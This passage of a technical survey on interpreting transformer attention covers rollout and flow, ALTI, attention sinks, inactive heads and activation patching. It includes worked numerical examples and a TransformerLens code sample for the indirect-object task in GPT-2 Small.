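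How much of the original token remains depends on how it is measured. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used gradients to estimate each input token's influence on the vectors inside BERT. A position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6 percent of the influence on its vector after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. The drop in the first layer is much steeper than the context-mixing ratio suggests. Gradients measure how strongly a small change in a token would affect a vector, while the mixing ratio compares the lengths of the parts that make up the vector.

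A token can contribute a small share of the vector at its position and still be identifiable from it. In the first three layers, the position's own token was always the largest single contributor. In later layers, *On Identifiability in Transformers* often recovered the token's identity with a learned linear mapping, even when another token contributed more. A vector can therefore change direction and still identify the word. This weakens one argument in *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), that token identity fades because the cosine between a token's vector and its original embedding drops substantially by the middle layers.

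Abdelhalim and colleagues also found that attention maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions. They don't quantify this, but it suggests that a plausible pattern in a heat map is weak evidence of a relation between two words.

Context changes the vectors of some words more than others. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 800 words into the same 128 sentence templates and compared each word's vectors across the sentences, using ten models. Words with specific meanings, such as famous names, kept relatively stable vectors, while less informative words, such as pronouns, took in more from their context. The mixing was also selective, as nouns for people changed the vector of "who" more than that of "which". A deep-layer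 weight on "Newton" is therefore more likely to concern the word itself than a weight on "he", which may also concern Newton.

This mixing can make a head's target look arbitrary, as in a *HeadVis* example where a head attends to an unrelated word. A researcher has to combine the patterns of several layers to trace the information back to the input.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to estimate how much information from each input token reaches later layers. Both treat the model as a network of paths through the layers, with attention weights on the connections.

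For example, suppose a model with two layers and one head per layer processes "Ada", "who" and "wrote". These are the relevant rows, with very small weights rounded to zero:

| Row | Ada | who | wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from "who" | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Layer 1, from "wrote" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, from "wrote" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In layer 2, "wrote" attends to the position of "who", which received most of its attention output from "Ada" in layer 1. "Wrote" never attends to "Ada" directly, but multiplying the weights along this path gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

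This ignores the residual stream, which also carries each position's own vector upward. Abnar and Zuidema therefore replace each attention pattern $A$ with

$$\hat A = 0.5A + 0.5I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which connects each position only to itself. The halves keep every row's sum at one. In the example, "who" now has weights of 0.4 and 0.6 in layer 1. "Wrote" has 0, 0.1 and 0.9 in layer 1 and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 in layer 2.

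Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds up all the paths to the same input token:

- "Ada": 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- "who": 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30
- "wrote": 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

For all positions at once, this is the matrix product $\hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}$, with the last layer on the left.

Attention flow treats the weights as capacities and calculates the maximum flow between a later position and an input token. A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity connection. The path to "Ada" has capacities of 0.4 and 0.4, so the flow is 0.4. The flow is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for "who" and 0.6 for "wrote". These values don't sum to one because the method calculates the maximum for each input token separately. In deeper networks, paths can share connections. Adding up the paths' lowest capacities would then count some capacity twice, so the calculation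 needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

| Measure for "wrote" after layer 2 | Ada | who | wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 weights | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Product of weights, no residual | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Rollout | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The rollout score for "Ada" depends almost entirely on how rollout treats the residual stream. Lowering attention's share of each layer's result from half to 19 percent, roughly the average for BERT, would reduce the score from 0.16 to 0.02.

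Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model they had trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder to measure how much the prediction depended on it, then compared the results with the attention scores. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw weights did better in the first layer, where little mixing had happened, with a correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.32 for both rollout and flow.

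The result didn't carry over well to a second model, a DistilBERT trained to classify the sentiment of reviews. The last-layer correlations between the scores and input gradients were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, so none of the three scores was much use there.

### Where rollout and flow fail

Rollout and flow don't use the value vectors or the MLPs. At least in the published tests, they also average the heads in each layer, so a head with a tiny output counts as much as one whose output dominates the layer.

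Because rollout leaves out the value vectors, it can make two positions look identical when their vectors differ. Suppose there are two tokens and each puts all its attention on the other. Rollout gives both positions the row (0.5, 0.5). In the actual model, the first position holds $x_1 + x_2 W_V W_O$ and the second holds $x_2 + x_1 W_V W_O$. These are equal for every input only if $W_V W_O$ is the identity matrix. In practice, the OV circuit can write the copied information in a different direction from the position's own, so later layers can tell the two apart.

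This error can be large in a trained model. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, calculated the rollout of DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image model, and measured its Dobrushin coefficient, which is zero if all rows of a matrix are the same and one if at least two rows have no overlap. Averaged over 512 images, the rollout had a coefficient of 0.0022, which implies that every part of the image ends up with almost the same mixture of the input. Yet DINOv2-L's outputs are good enough for labelling individual pixels and estimating their depth, which would be impossible if the positions had become interchangeable. Rola concludes that the parts of the model missing from rollout must keep the positions distinct: the value projections, the MLPs, the normalization and the learned scaling of each layer's output.

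Causal masks create a different problem because the first token can attend only to itself, so any rollout path that reaches it stays there. Suppose every row in a 32-layer model put 0.708 of its weight on the first token, the average for LLaMA-8B. After the residual correction, each layer would move 35.4 percent of the remaining share to the first token. After 32 layers, all other tokens together would have less than a millionth of the total.

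Abnar and Zuidema expected a bias toward early tokens in models with causal masks and recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to. That correction doesn't remove an attention sink, because the sink's weight is far above an even share. Leaving the sink out and rescaling the rows, as for entropy, is more direct, though early tokens keep some advantage because more paths lead to them. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a similar effect in the models themselves, where early tokens influence later ones both directly and through the tokens in between.

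Flow also takes too long to compute for long texts. Abnar and Zuidema report that its running time grows as $d^2 n^4$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, while rollout's grows as $d n^2$. With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, flow takes about $10^{15}$ steps and rollout about 32 million. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason.

### Adding values and normalization to rollout

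Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the matrix multiplication of rollout but replaced the attention weights. Their method, ALTI, first splits the vector after the attention step, $y_i$, into the parts $t_{ij}$ that come from each position $j$. These parts include the value vectors, the output projection, the residual stream and the layer normalization. It then scores each part by its distance from the whole:

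$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ij}\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ik}\rVert_1\right)}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Ferrando and colleagues chose it because a few coordinates in these models are very large and would dominate a norm that squares them. The scores for a position are never negative and sum to one, so the score matrices of successive layers can be multiplied as in rollout.

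To test the method, they deleted the words it ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, averaged over several deletion rates. These are the results for BERT on two sets of film reviews:

| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 |
| Rollout with value norms and normalization (Globenc) | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 |
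| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 |

Rollout was the weakest of the eight methods Ferrando and colleagues compared on both sets, so its high correlations on the verb task seem to be a poor guide to its general performance. Direction mattered more than length here too. On short reviews, scoring each part by its norm gave a result of 0.134, while using a distance based on the same kind of norm gave 0.300.

ALTI leaves out the classifier above the last layer, so it can't explain why the model predicted one class over another. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* addresses that question by combining attention with gradients for a chosen class. ALTI also omits the MLPs' changes to each vector, and its tests covered only models without causal masks. With a causal mask, multiplying the layers' contribution matrices still favours the first token. If each layer gave that token a contribution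 of only 5 percent, it would have about 81 percent after 32 layers.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that a distance doesn't show whether a vector supports the output or opposes it. In the worked row, without the residual stream or normalization, "sat" points against the output and lies farther from it than a zero vector would. ALTI would give "sat" a score of zero, the same as a token that added nothing, although its contribution weight is −0.152. But Cunningham and Muça Cirone didn't include a distance-based measure in their removal tests, so they haven't measured whether this makes ALTI perform worse. Contribution weights are also limited, because they describe one layer at a time and don't trace information back to the input.

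The Value Zeroing method in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) sets a token's value vector to zero in one layer and measures how much the other positions' vectors change after the whole layer, including the MLP. It doesn't split the output into parts, and it captures effects that a sum of vectors misses. However, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that the method requires many forward passes.

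The choice of test also affects these rankings. Deleting words produces unnatural text, so part of the drop in probability may come from the damage to the sentence. *ICE* (2026) compared attention and gradient scores for seven language models in six languages and found that the results varied with the model and the method of removing words. For LFM2 in French, gradients scored 73.4 percent for faithfulness and attention 59.6 percent, while for Qwen in German attention was slightly ahead, at 82.7 percent compared with 80.4 percent. The differences were at most 2.1 percent on long film reviews, compared with 11.8 percent on short ones. A measure that does well on single sentences may therefore be hard to distinguish from others on long texts, where researchers most need one.

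## Why the first token receives so much attention

The first token has needed special treatment in almost every measure so far, from entropy to rollout. In many heads it receives most of the attention weight whatever the text is about, which makes it the most common attention sink.

### Measuring the sink

The usual measure is the sink rate, the share of a model's heads that put a large average weight on the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average that weight over all query positions in a text of $T$ tokens and count the heads above a threshold $\epsilon$:

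$$\bar a^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a^{(l,h)}_{i1}, \qquad \text{sink rate} = \frac{\text{number of heads with } \bar a^{(l,h)} > \epsilon}{\text{number of heads}}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.3$ and texts of 64 tokens, the sink rate was 99 percent in Llama-3-8B, 97 percent in Mistral-7B and 77 percent in GPT2-XL. When random tokens replaced the text, the rate in Llama-3-8B fell only to 91 percent.

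The threshold has a large effect. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B with a threshold of 0.3. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports 46.0 percent for the same model with a threshold of 0.8 and different prompts, rising to 73.5 percent for the 70B model and 78.3 percent for the 405B model.

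Text length also affects the sink rate, because early query positions can attend to few tokens besides the first. A head that spreads its weight evenly has an average first-token weight of 0.07 on a text of 64 tokens but 0.21 on one of 16, so at a threshold of 0.2 it would count as a sink head only on the shorter text. Sink rates are comparable only at the same threshold and text length.

### From a name to a mechanism

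Xiao, Tian and colleagues named the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted to run models on endless text by keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026), perplexity rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out of the cache, and keeping four of them there brought it back down.

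In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues linked sinks to massive activations, a few coordinates of the residual stream with values thousands of times larger than the rest. Gu and colleagues then trained small models and found that, in their standard setup, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps. They also found that the first token's key has an unusually small norm. It still gets high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries.

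Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the steps from massive activation to sink in the Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear transformation to it in every text.
2. An early MLP amplifies the result in a few coordinates. In the seven models they tested, at least 98 percent of the vocabulary triggered this at the first position.
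3. Before the next attention layer, normalization divides the vector by its overall size. A vector of (1000, −500, 1, 2) becomes about (1.79, −0.89, 0.002, 0.004), so anything that the last two coordinates carried about the word is almost gone.
4. The first token's key is therefore nearly the same in every text, and a head can learn queries that match it.

In the middle layers, a weight on the first position has little to do with the word there. Massive activations are only one cause of the heavy attention to that position. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a different arrangement of normalization, its largest activations fell from 3,818 to 92, but its sink rate fell only from 46 to 42 percent.

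### Is it the token or the position?

If the sink depended only on the sequence-start token, it would follow that token to a new position. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this by swapping the start token with the token at position 16 in 100 texts. The table gives sink rates in percent:

| Model | Position 1, before | Position 1, after | Position 16, after |
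|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.2 | 91.8 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.8 | 88.6 | 43.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 98.3 | 16.8 | 63.8 |

Before the swap, the rate at position 16 was practically zero. The rates after the swap can add up to more than 100 because one head can exceed the threshold at both positions. In the Llama models, both the token and the position produce a sink. In Mistral, the sink comes mostly from the token.

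Peng and colleagues got similar results when they removed the start token. The sink rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 93.7 to 89.4 percent. The whole drop was in the first two layers, and from the third layer on, the rate was 95.4 percent with or without the token. Mistral's rate, however, fell from 87.5 to 1.9 percent, which they attribute to training with a sliding window, in which later tokens can't attend to the first position. Mistral's prediction loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, so a model can lose nearly its entire sink without its predictions getting worse.

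A model trained with a fixed start token can depend on that token to form an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with a start token always in first place. When these models were run without it, the sink rate fell from 91 percent to almost zero and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed start token formed a sink on whatever token came first.

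Repeating the token is also harmful. In Llama-3.2-1B, using eight copies of the start token instead of one raised the loss from 3.22 to 3.92. When Peng and colleagues left out the start token and repeated the first ordinary token eight times, the loss rose less, from 3.32 to 3.66. Gu and colleagues filled whole texts with a single repeated token. The sink rate in Llama and Mistral dropped to zero because every position had the same vector, so the attention weight spread over all of them.

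What, then, makes the first position special? Rotary position embeddings are an obvious candidate. Kiya and colleagues gave the first key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. In a separate experiment, they forced position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer, as the first position always must. Neither experiment used a start token, and the figures are again sink rates in percent:

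| Model | Position 1, normal | Position 1, new rotation | Position 16, normal | Position 16, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1 | 92.7 | 0.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2 | 91.3 | 0.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 0.0 | 50.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4 | 75.5 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.4 | 15.3 | 3.7 | 15.1 |

Changing the rotation hardly weakened the sink in any model, though the test did not change the queries' rotations. Forcing a position to attend to itself created a sink where there had been almost none in four of the five models. This fits the first step of the mechanism above, in which the causal mask keeps other tokens' value vectors out of the first position and later layers respond to the unmixed result.

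### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 uses learned position vectors instead of rotary embeddings, and its queries include a learned bias $b_Q$ that is the same at every position. Each score therefore contains the term $b_Q \cdot k_j$, which raises or lowers the score of key position $j$ equally for all query positions.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that this term is exceptionally large for the first position. The first layer's MLP turns that position's vector into a massive activation, and the key matrices map it to a direction close to $b_Q$. They tested the circuit on 300 texts of 40 tokens and averaged the first-token weight over only the second half of each text, which reduces the bias from early rows.

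| Intervention | Weight on first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the unprocessed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns with massive activations | 0.367 |
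| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

This is convincing because the token's identity makes no difference in the controls, and neither do random columns or the unprocessed position vectors. But Llama models have strong sinks without a query bias or learned position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce the same behaviour through different circuits, so a method that removes the sink from one may fail in another.

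### What the sink is for

The most common explanation is that attending to the first token lets a head add very little when the pattern it responds to is absent. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head adds a lot after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

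Experiments that give heads another way to do nothing support this explanation. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which sets each weight separately and lets them all be near zero, and found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters. Sun and colleagues added gates that can shrink a head's output. A gate computed from the current residual stream cut the sink rate from 46.0 to 4.5 percent without making predictions worse. The rate was still 42.2 percent with a fixed gate and 31.2 percent with a variable gate shared by all heads. The sink seems to substitute for a gate that each head can close separately for each input.

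Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also limit mixing between positions. Too much mixing in a deep model could make the vectors too similar to tell apart. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the start token. This suggests that sinks limit mixing, but the missing sink may not be the only reason for the difference, because their own small models show that removing a start token can badly damage a model that depends on it.

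If the brake explanation is right, models trained on longer texts should also have stronger sinks, but the evidence conflicts. In the 120-million-parameter models, sinks were almost absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and much more common after training on longer ones. But when Sun and colleagues raised the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens in 7-billion-parameter models, the sink rate rose only from 42 to 46 percent. When they kept the maximum at 4,096 but trained only on predictions from position 1,024 onward, the rate fell to 13 percent. They infer that sinks help some heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

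The two studies also differed in model size and amount of training data, and the effect of length may level off before 256 tokens. The drop to 13 percent is harder to explain if attention to the first token acts as a brake, since a model that predicts only from long contexts should need that brake most.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone dispute that the sink is passive. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector has an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with other tokens' value vectors, which have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another. They argue that many small weights on irrelevant tokens add up to a drift in this shared direction, and that the first token's value vector cancels it. When they shrank that vector toward zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily. If the vector were only a placeholder, shrinking it should have made little difference.

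They also found that a head's output is often smallest when the weight on the first token is well below one. They approximate the length of the output as

$$\lVert o \rVert \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the first token, $s$ and $\kappa$ are the lengths of its value vector and of a typical other one, and $\gamma$ is their dot product. With $s = 0.5$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.1$, the output has a length of 0.50 if all the weight is on the first token, but only 0.41 if the weight is 0.76.

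This pattern is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks, because the same formula puts the minimum below one whenever $\gamma$ is less than $s^2$, including when the vectors are at right angles. The perplexity test is stronger evidence, although later layers may have adapted to a constant present in every text. Rotating the vector while keeping its length would help distinguish these possibilities.

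The three explanations overlap more than their wording suggests. A head that adds almost nothing to the residual stream also mixes almost no information between tokens, so "idle" and "brake" can describe the same behaviour in one head and in the whole model. Suppression is compatible with both because it can produce a small output. It conflicts only with the idea that the first token's value vector can be ignored.

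### Models trained to have no sink

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced the best-known design without a sink, in which a gate computed from the query position multiplies the attention output. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the gate reduced the average weight on the first token in a 15-billion-parameter model from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. These percentages are average weights, not sink rates like the similar numbers in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the effect in models of about one million parameters, which may be too small to show it. The large open model Kimi K3 uses gated attention in its softmax layers.

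In a model with gated attention, low attention weights on the first token don't mean that the heads are active, because that information is now in the gate values rather than in those weights.

Learned sink logits, described earlier, remove the first-token sink less completely. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a sink logit like the one in gpt-oss absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the sink logit out of the final model. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token can also keep a substantial share of attention in DeepSeek-V4, and recommends adding that share to the sink logit's when estimating how active a head is.

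A model can perform well with attention sinks. Peng and colleagues trained models with two methods that make the sink form earlier, and both methods performed about as well as gated attention.

### When to mask the first column

On a heat map with one colour scale, a first column of 0.9 makes the other weights look blank. Masking that column is reasonable when studying where a head directs the rest of its weight, as with a template score or a comparison between two content words. The column should stay when measuring how active a head is or when comparing heads, layers or models. If the column is masked, it helps to print each row's first-token weight beside the map.

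Renormalising the rest of the row to sum to one is riskier than masking. Here are two rows from one head:

| | First token | cat | the | "cat" renormalised | "the" renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Row B | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.720 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.049 | 0.361 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After renormalising, row A appears to show strong attention to "cat", although the actual weight is only 0.018, less than in row B. The averages also depend on whether the rows are renormalised before or after averaging. Renormalising each row first gives "cat" and "the" 0.50 each, as in the table. Averaging the original rows first gives "cat" 0.12 and "the" 0.88, because row A has little weight left. Averaging first is usually better for describing what a head does overall, since it doesn't inflate rows in which the head was nearly inactive.

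In bfloat16, rounding can change a first-token weight near 0.98 by about 0.002, which is a tenth of the 0.02 left for the other tokens. When renormalizing the other weights, it is therefore safer to divide by their sum than by one minus the first weight.

Some models, including Qwen and OLMo, have no start token, so their first column belongs to a real word. Masking that column may remove genuine attention to the word in the earliest layers. Other columns can also be sinks. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes heads in layer 24 of OLMo that split their weight between the first token and the first period, even after the researchers shuffled the words. If a column has high weights across unrelated texts, or always falls on punctuation, it probably needs the same treatment as the first.

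The first position can also carry information about the prompt. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) let the start token attend to the whole prompt in one layer. The start token then received a smaller share of attention, and the prompt's content received more. Masking the first column in such a model would hide a real path from the prompt to later tokens.

### Idle on this input

A head with 0.4 of its weight on the first token still has 0.6 for other positions, so the high sink rates don't show that nearly all heads are idle. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how many heads a model can do without by setting some to zero during a multiple-choice knowledge test, with a new selection for each input. Across 14 models, they could remove just over 12 percent of heads on average while keeping accuracy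 within one percentage point of the original.

The most reliable measure for choosing which heads to remove was the average length of a head's output vector, divided by the average for its layer. Selecting heads by first-token weight missed more than 7 percent of the inactive heads on average, because a head can also produce a tiny output by attending to several tokens with short value vectors.

The choice has to be made for each input because a head's activity depends on the text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe an earlier study in which removing one head of Llama-2-7B affected the model's predictions on code from GitHub but not on Wikipedia articles.

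Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads permanently instead, starting with those that put the most weight on the start token. In Gemma-3-4B, removing 12.5 percent of heads lowered average accuracy on eight tests only slightly, from 64.8 to 64.1 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 25 percent lowered it from 67.3 to 63.1 percent and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.71 to 20.55. Many of those heads looked expendable individually and on multiple-choice questions, but removing them together made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

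## Changing the weights: patching, masking and freezing

To test whether a model needs a head's particular attention weights, a researcher can change those weights during a run and leave the rest of the model alone. Removing the whole head tests only whether the model needs that head. Activation patching replaces the weights with those from another run, attention knockout blocks chosen positions, and freezing keeps the weights fixed while something else changes.

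### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into a run on a different prompt and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for it, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

A common test case is the indirect-object task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* applies patching to this task as follows:

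1. Run the clean prompt, the sentence above, and save its activations. The model predicts "Mary".
2. Run a corrupted prompt that differs in one word: "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to". The model predicts "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output moves back towards "Mary".

The prompts have the same grammar and mention the same people, so most of the model's computation is the same in both. The patch therefore tests only the part that depends on which name occurs twice.

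The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both names equally, such as recognizing that a person should come next, cancels out. Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs puts the effect on a convenient scale:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

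An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. In the demo, the average logit difference over eight prompts is 3.55 for the clean run and −3.55 for the corrupted one. A patch that raised the corrupted run's difference to −1.42 would have an effect of 2.13/7.10, or 0.30. The eight prompts include each pair of names in both roles, because GPT-2 Small gives some names higher logits regardless of the sentence. Its final normalization alone raises the logit of "John" by 1 relative to "Mary".

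An effect of 0.5 is ambiguous when the clean and corrupted logit differences are equal in size and opposite in sign, as they are here. A patch that entirely removed the model's preference would give a logit difference of 0, which also counts as an effect of 0.5.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the answer depends on the clean one. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough, the first test finds both and the second finds neither. If the answer requires both heads, the results are reversed.

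### Code for one head's pattern

This code patches the attention pattern of head 9 in layer 9, which the demo writes as L9H9, counting from zero:

```python
clean = bridge.to_tokens(
    "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to")
corrupted = bridge.to_tokens(
    "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to")
assert clean.shape == corrupted.shape

mary, john = bridge.to_single_token(" Mary"), bridge.to_single_token(" John")
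def logit_diff(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]).item()

name = "blocks.9.attn.hook_pattern"
clean_logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(clean, names_filter=name)

def patch_pattern(pattern, hook):
    pattern = pattern.clone()
    pattern[:, 9] = cache[name][:, 9]        # every row of head 9
    return pattern

patched_logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch_pattern)])

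base = logit_diff(bridge(corrupted))
effect = (logit_diff(patched_logits) - base) / (logit_diff(clean_logits) - base)
```

The shape check catches only some misaligned prompts. If one prompt is a token longer, the patterns have different sizes and the patch fails with an error. If the prompts have the same length but a name comes one position later in one of them, the code runs and copies weights to the wrong words. Names that take up two tokens are a common cause. All eight prompts in the demo have 15 tokens, with single-token names in matching positions.

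TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.patching* documents ready-made functions that repeat the patch for every head. One patches the output, queries, keys, values and pattern of each head in turn, which takes 720 runs for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. Another patches each entry of each pattern separately, which takes 32,400 runs on a 15-token prompt. If this is too slow, attribution patching can estimate all the effects at once from gradients. TransformerLens describes it as a good approximation for small activations, such as the output of a single head.

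### Pattern, queries, keys, values or output

Each kind of patch changes a different part of the head:

| Patched activation | What comes from the clean run | What stays as in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Where the head attends | The value vectors |
| Queries | What each query position matches | Keys and value vectors |
| Keys | What each key position offers for matching | Queries and value vectors |
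| Values | What the head copies | The pattern |
| Head output | The whole result | Nothing in this head |

In the indirect-object task, patching the pattern and patching the values give nearly opposite results:

| Heads | Effect of patching the pattern | Effect of patching the values | Where the heads attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3H0, L5H5, L6H9 | large | small | From the repeated name to its first occurrence or the token after it |
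| L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | small | large | From the last token to the repeated name |
| L9H9, L10H7, L11H10 | large | small | From the last token to the indirect object |

These results fit the account that Wang and colleagues give. The early heads detect that a name has occurred before. The middle heads, which they call S-inhibition heads, carry this information to the last token. Late heads called name movers then attend to the other name and copy it. (L10H7 and L11H10 attend in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers.)

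The small pattern effect of the middle heads means that their weights are similar in both runs, not that the weights are unimportant. From the last token, the four S-inhibition heads put an average weight of 0.51 on the repeated name. That name is at the same position in both prompts, so copying the clean pattern into the corrupted run changes almost nothing.

TransformerLens also notes that the pattern effect and the value effect add up to roughly the effect of patching the head's output. The formula for the weighted sum explains this. Let $a_j$ and $v_j$ be the corrupted weights and values in one row, and $a'_j$ and $v'_j$ the clean ones. The change in the sum is

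$$\sum_j a'_j v'_j - \sum_j a_j v_j = \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\,v_j + \sum_j a_j\,(v'_j - v_j) + \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)(v'_j - v_j)$$

Patching the pattern produces the first term on the right, and patching the values produces the second. The third appears only when both change at the same position, so it is small for a head whose pattern or values are nearly the same in the two runs.

A pattern patch alone can't explain why a late head's pattern differs between the prompts. Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along a chosen route. They replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs only where these enter the name movers' queries. The name movers then shifted attention weight from the indirect object to the first occurrence of the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads therefore affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend.

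Wang and colleagues also used patching to test what information these heads pass on. They replaced the early heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that signalled a different position for the repeated name. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they changed the name but kept its position, the drop was less than 8 percent. The early heads therefore seem to pass on mainly where the name first occurs, and much less which name it is.

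### Finding heads by patching queries

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) uses query patches to find heads that select items from a list. In one example, a prompt asks Llama-70B to find the fruit in a list, and a second asks for the vehicle in a different list. At the last token of the second prompt, one head attends to the vehicle. Replacing its query there with the query from the first prompt made the head attend to the fruit in the second list instead. The keys had not changed, so the query must carry the criterion "is this a fruit?".

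They saved the queries before the rotary position embedding. The model then rotated each patched query according to its new position, which kept the old position out of the patch.

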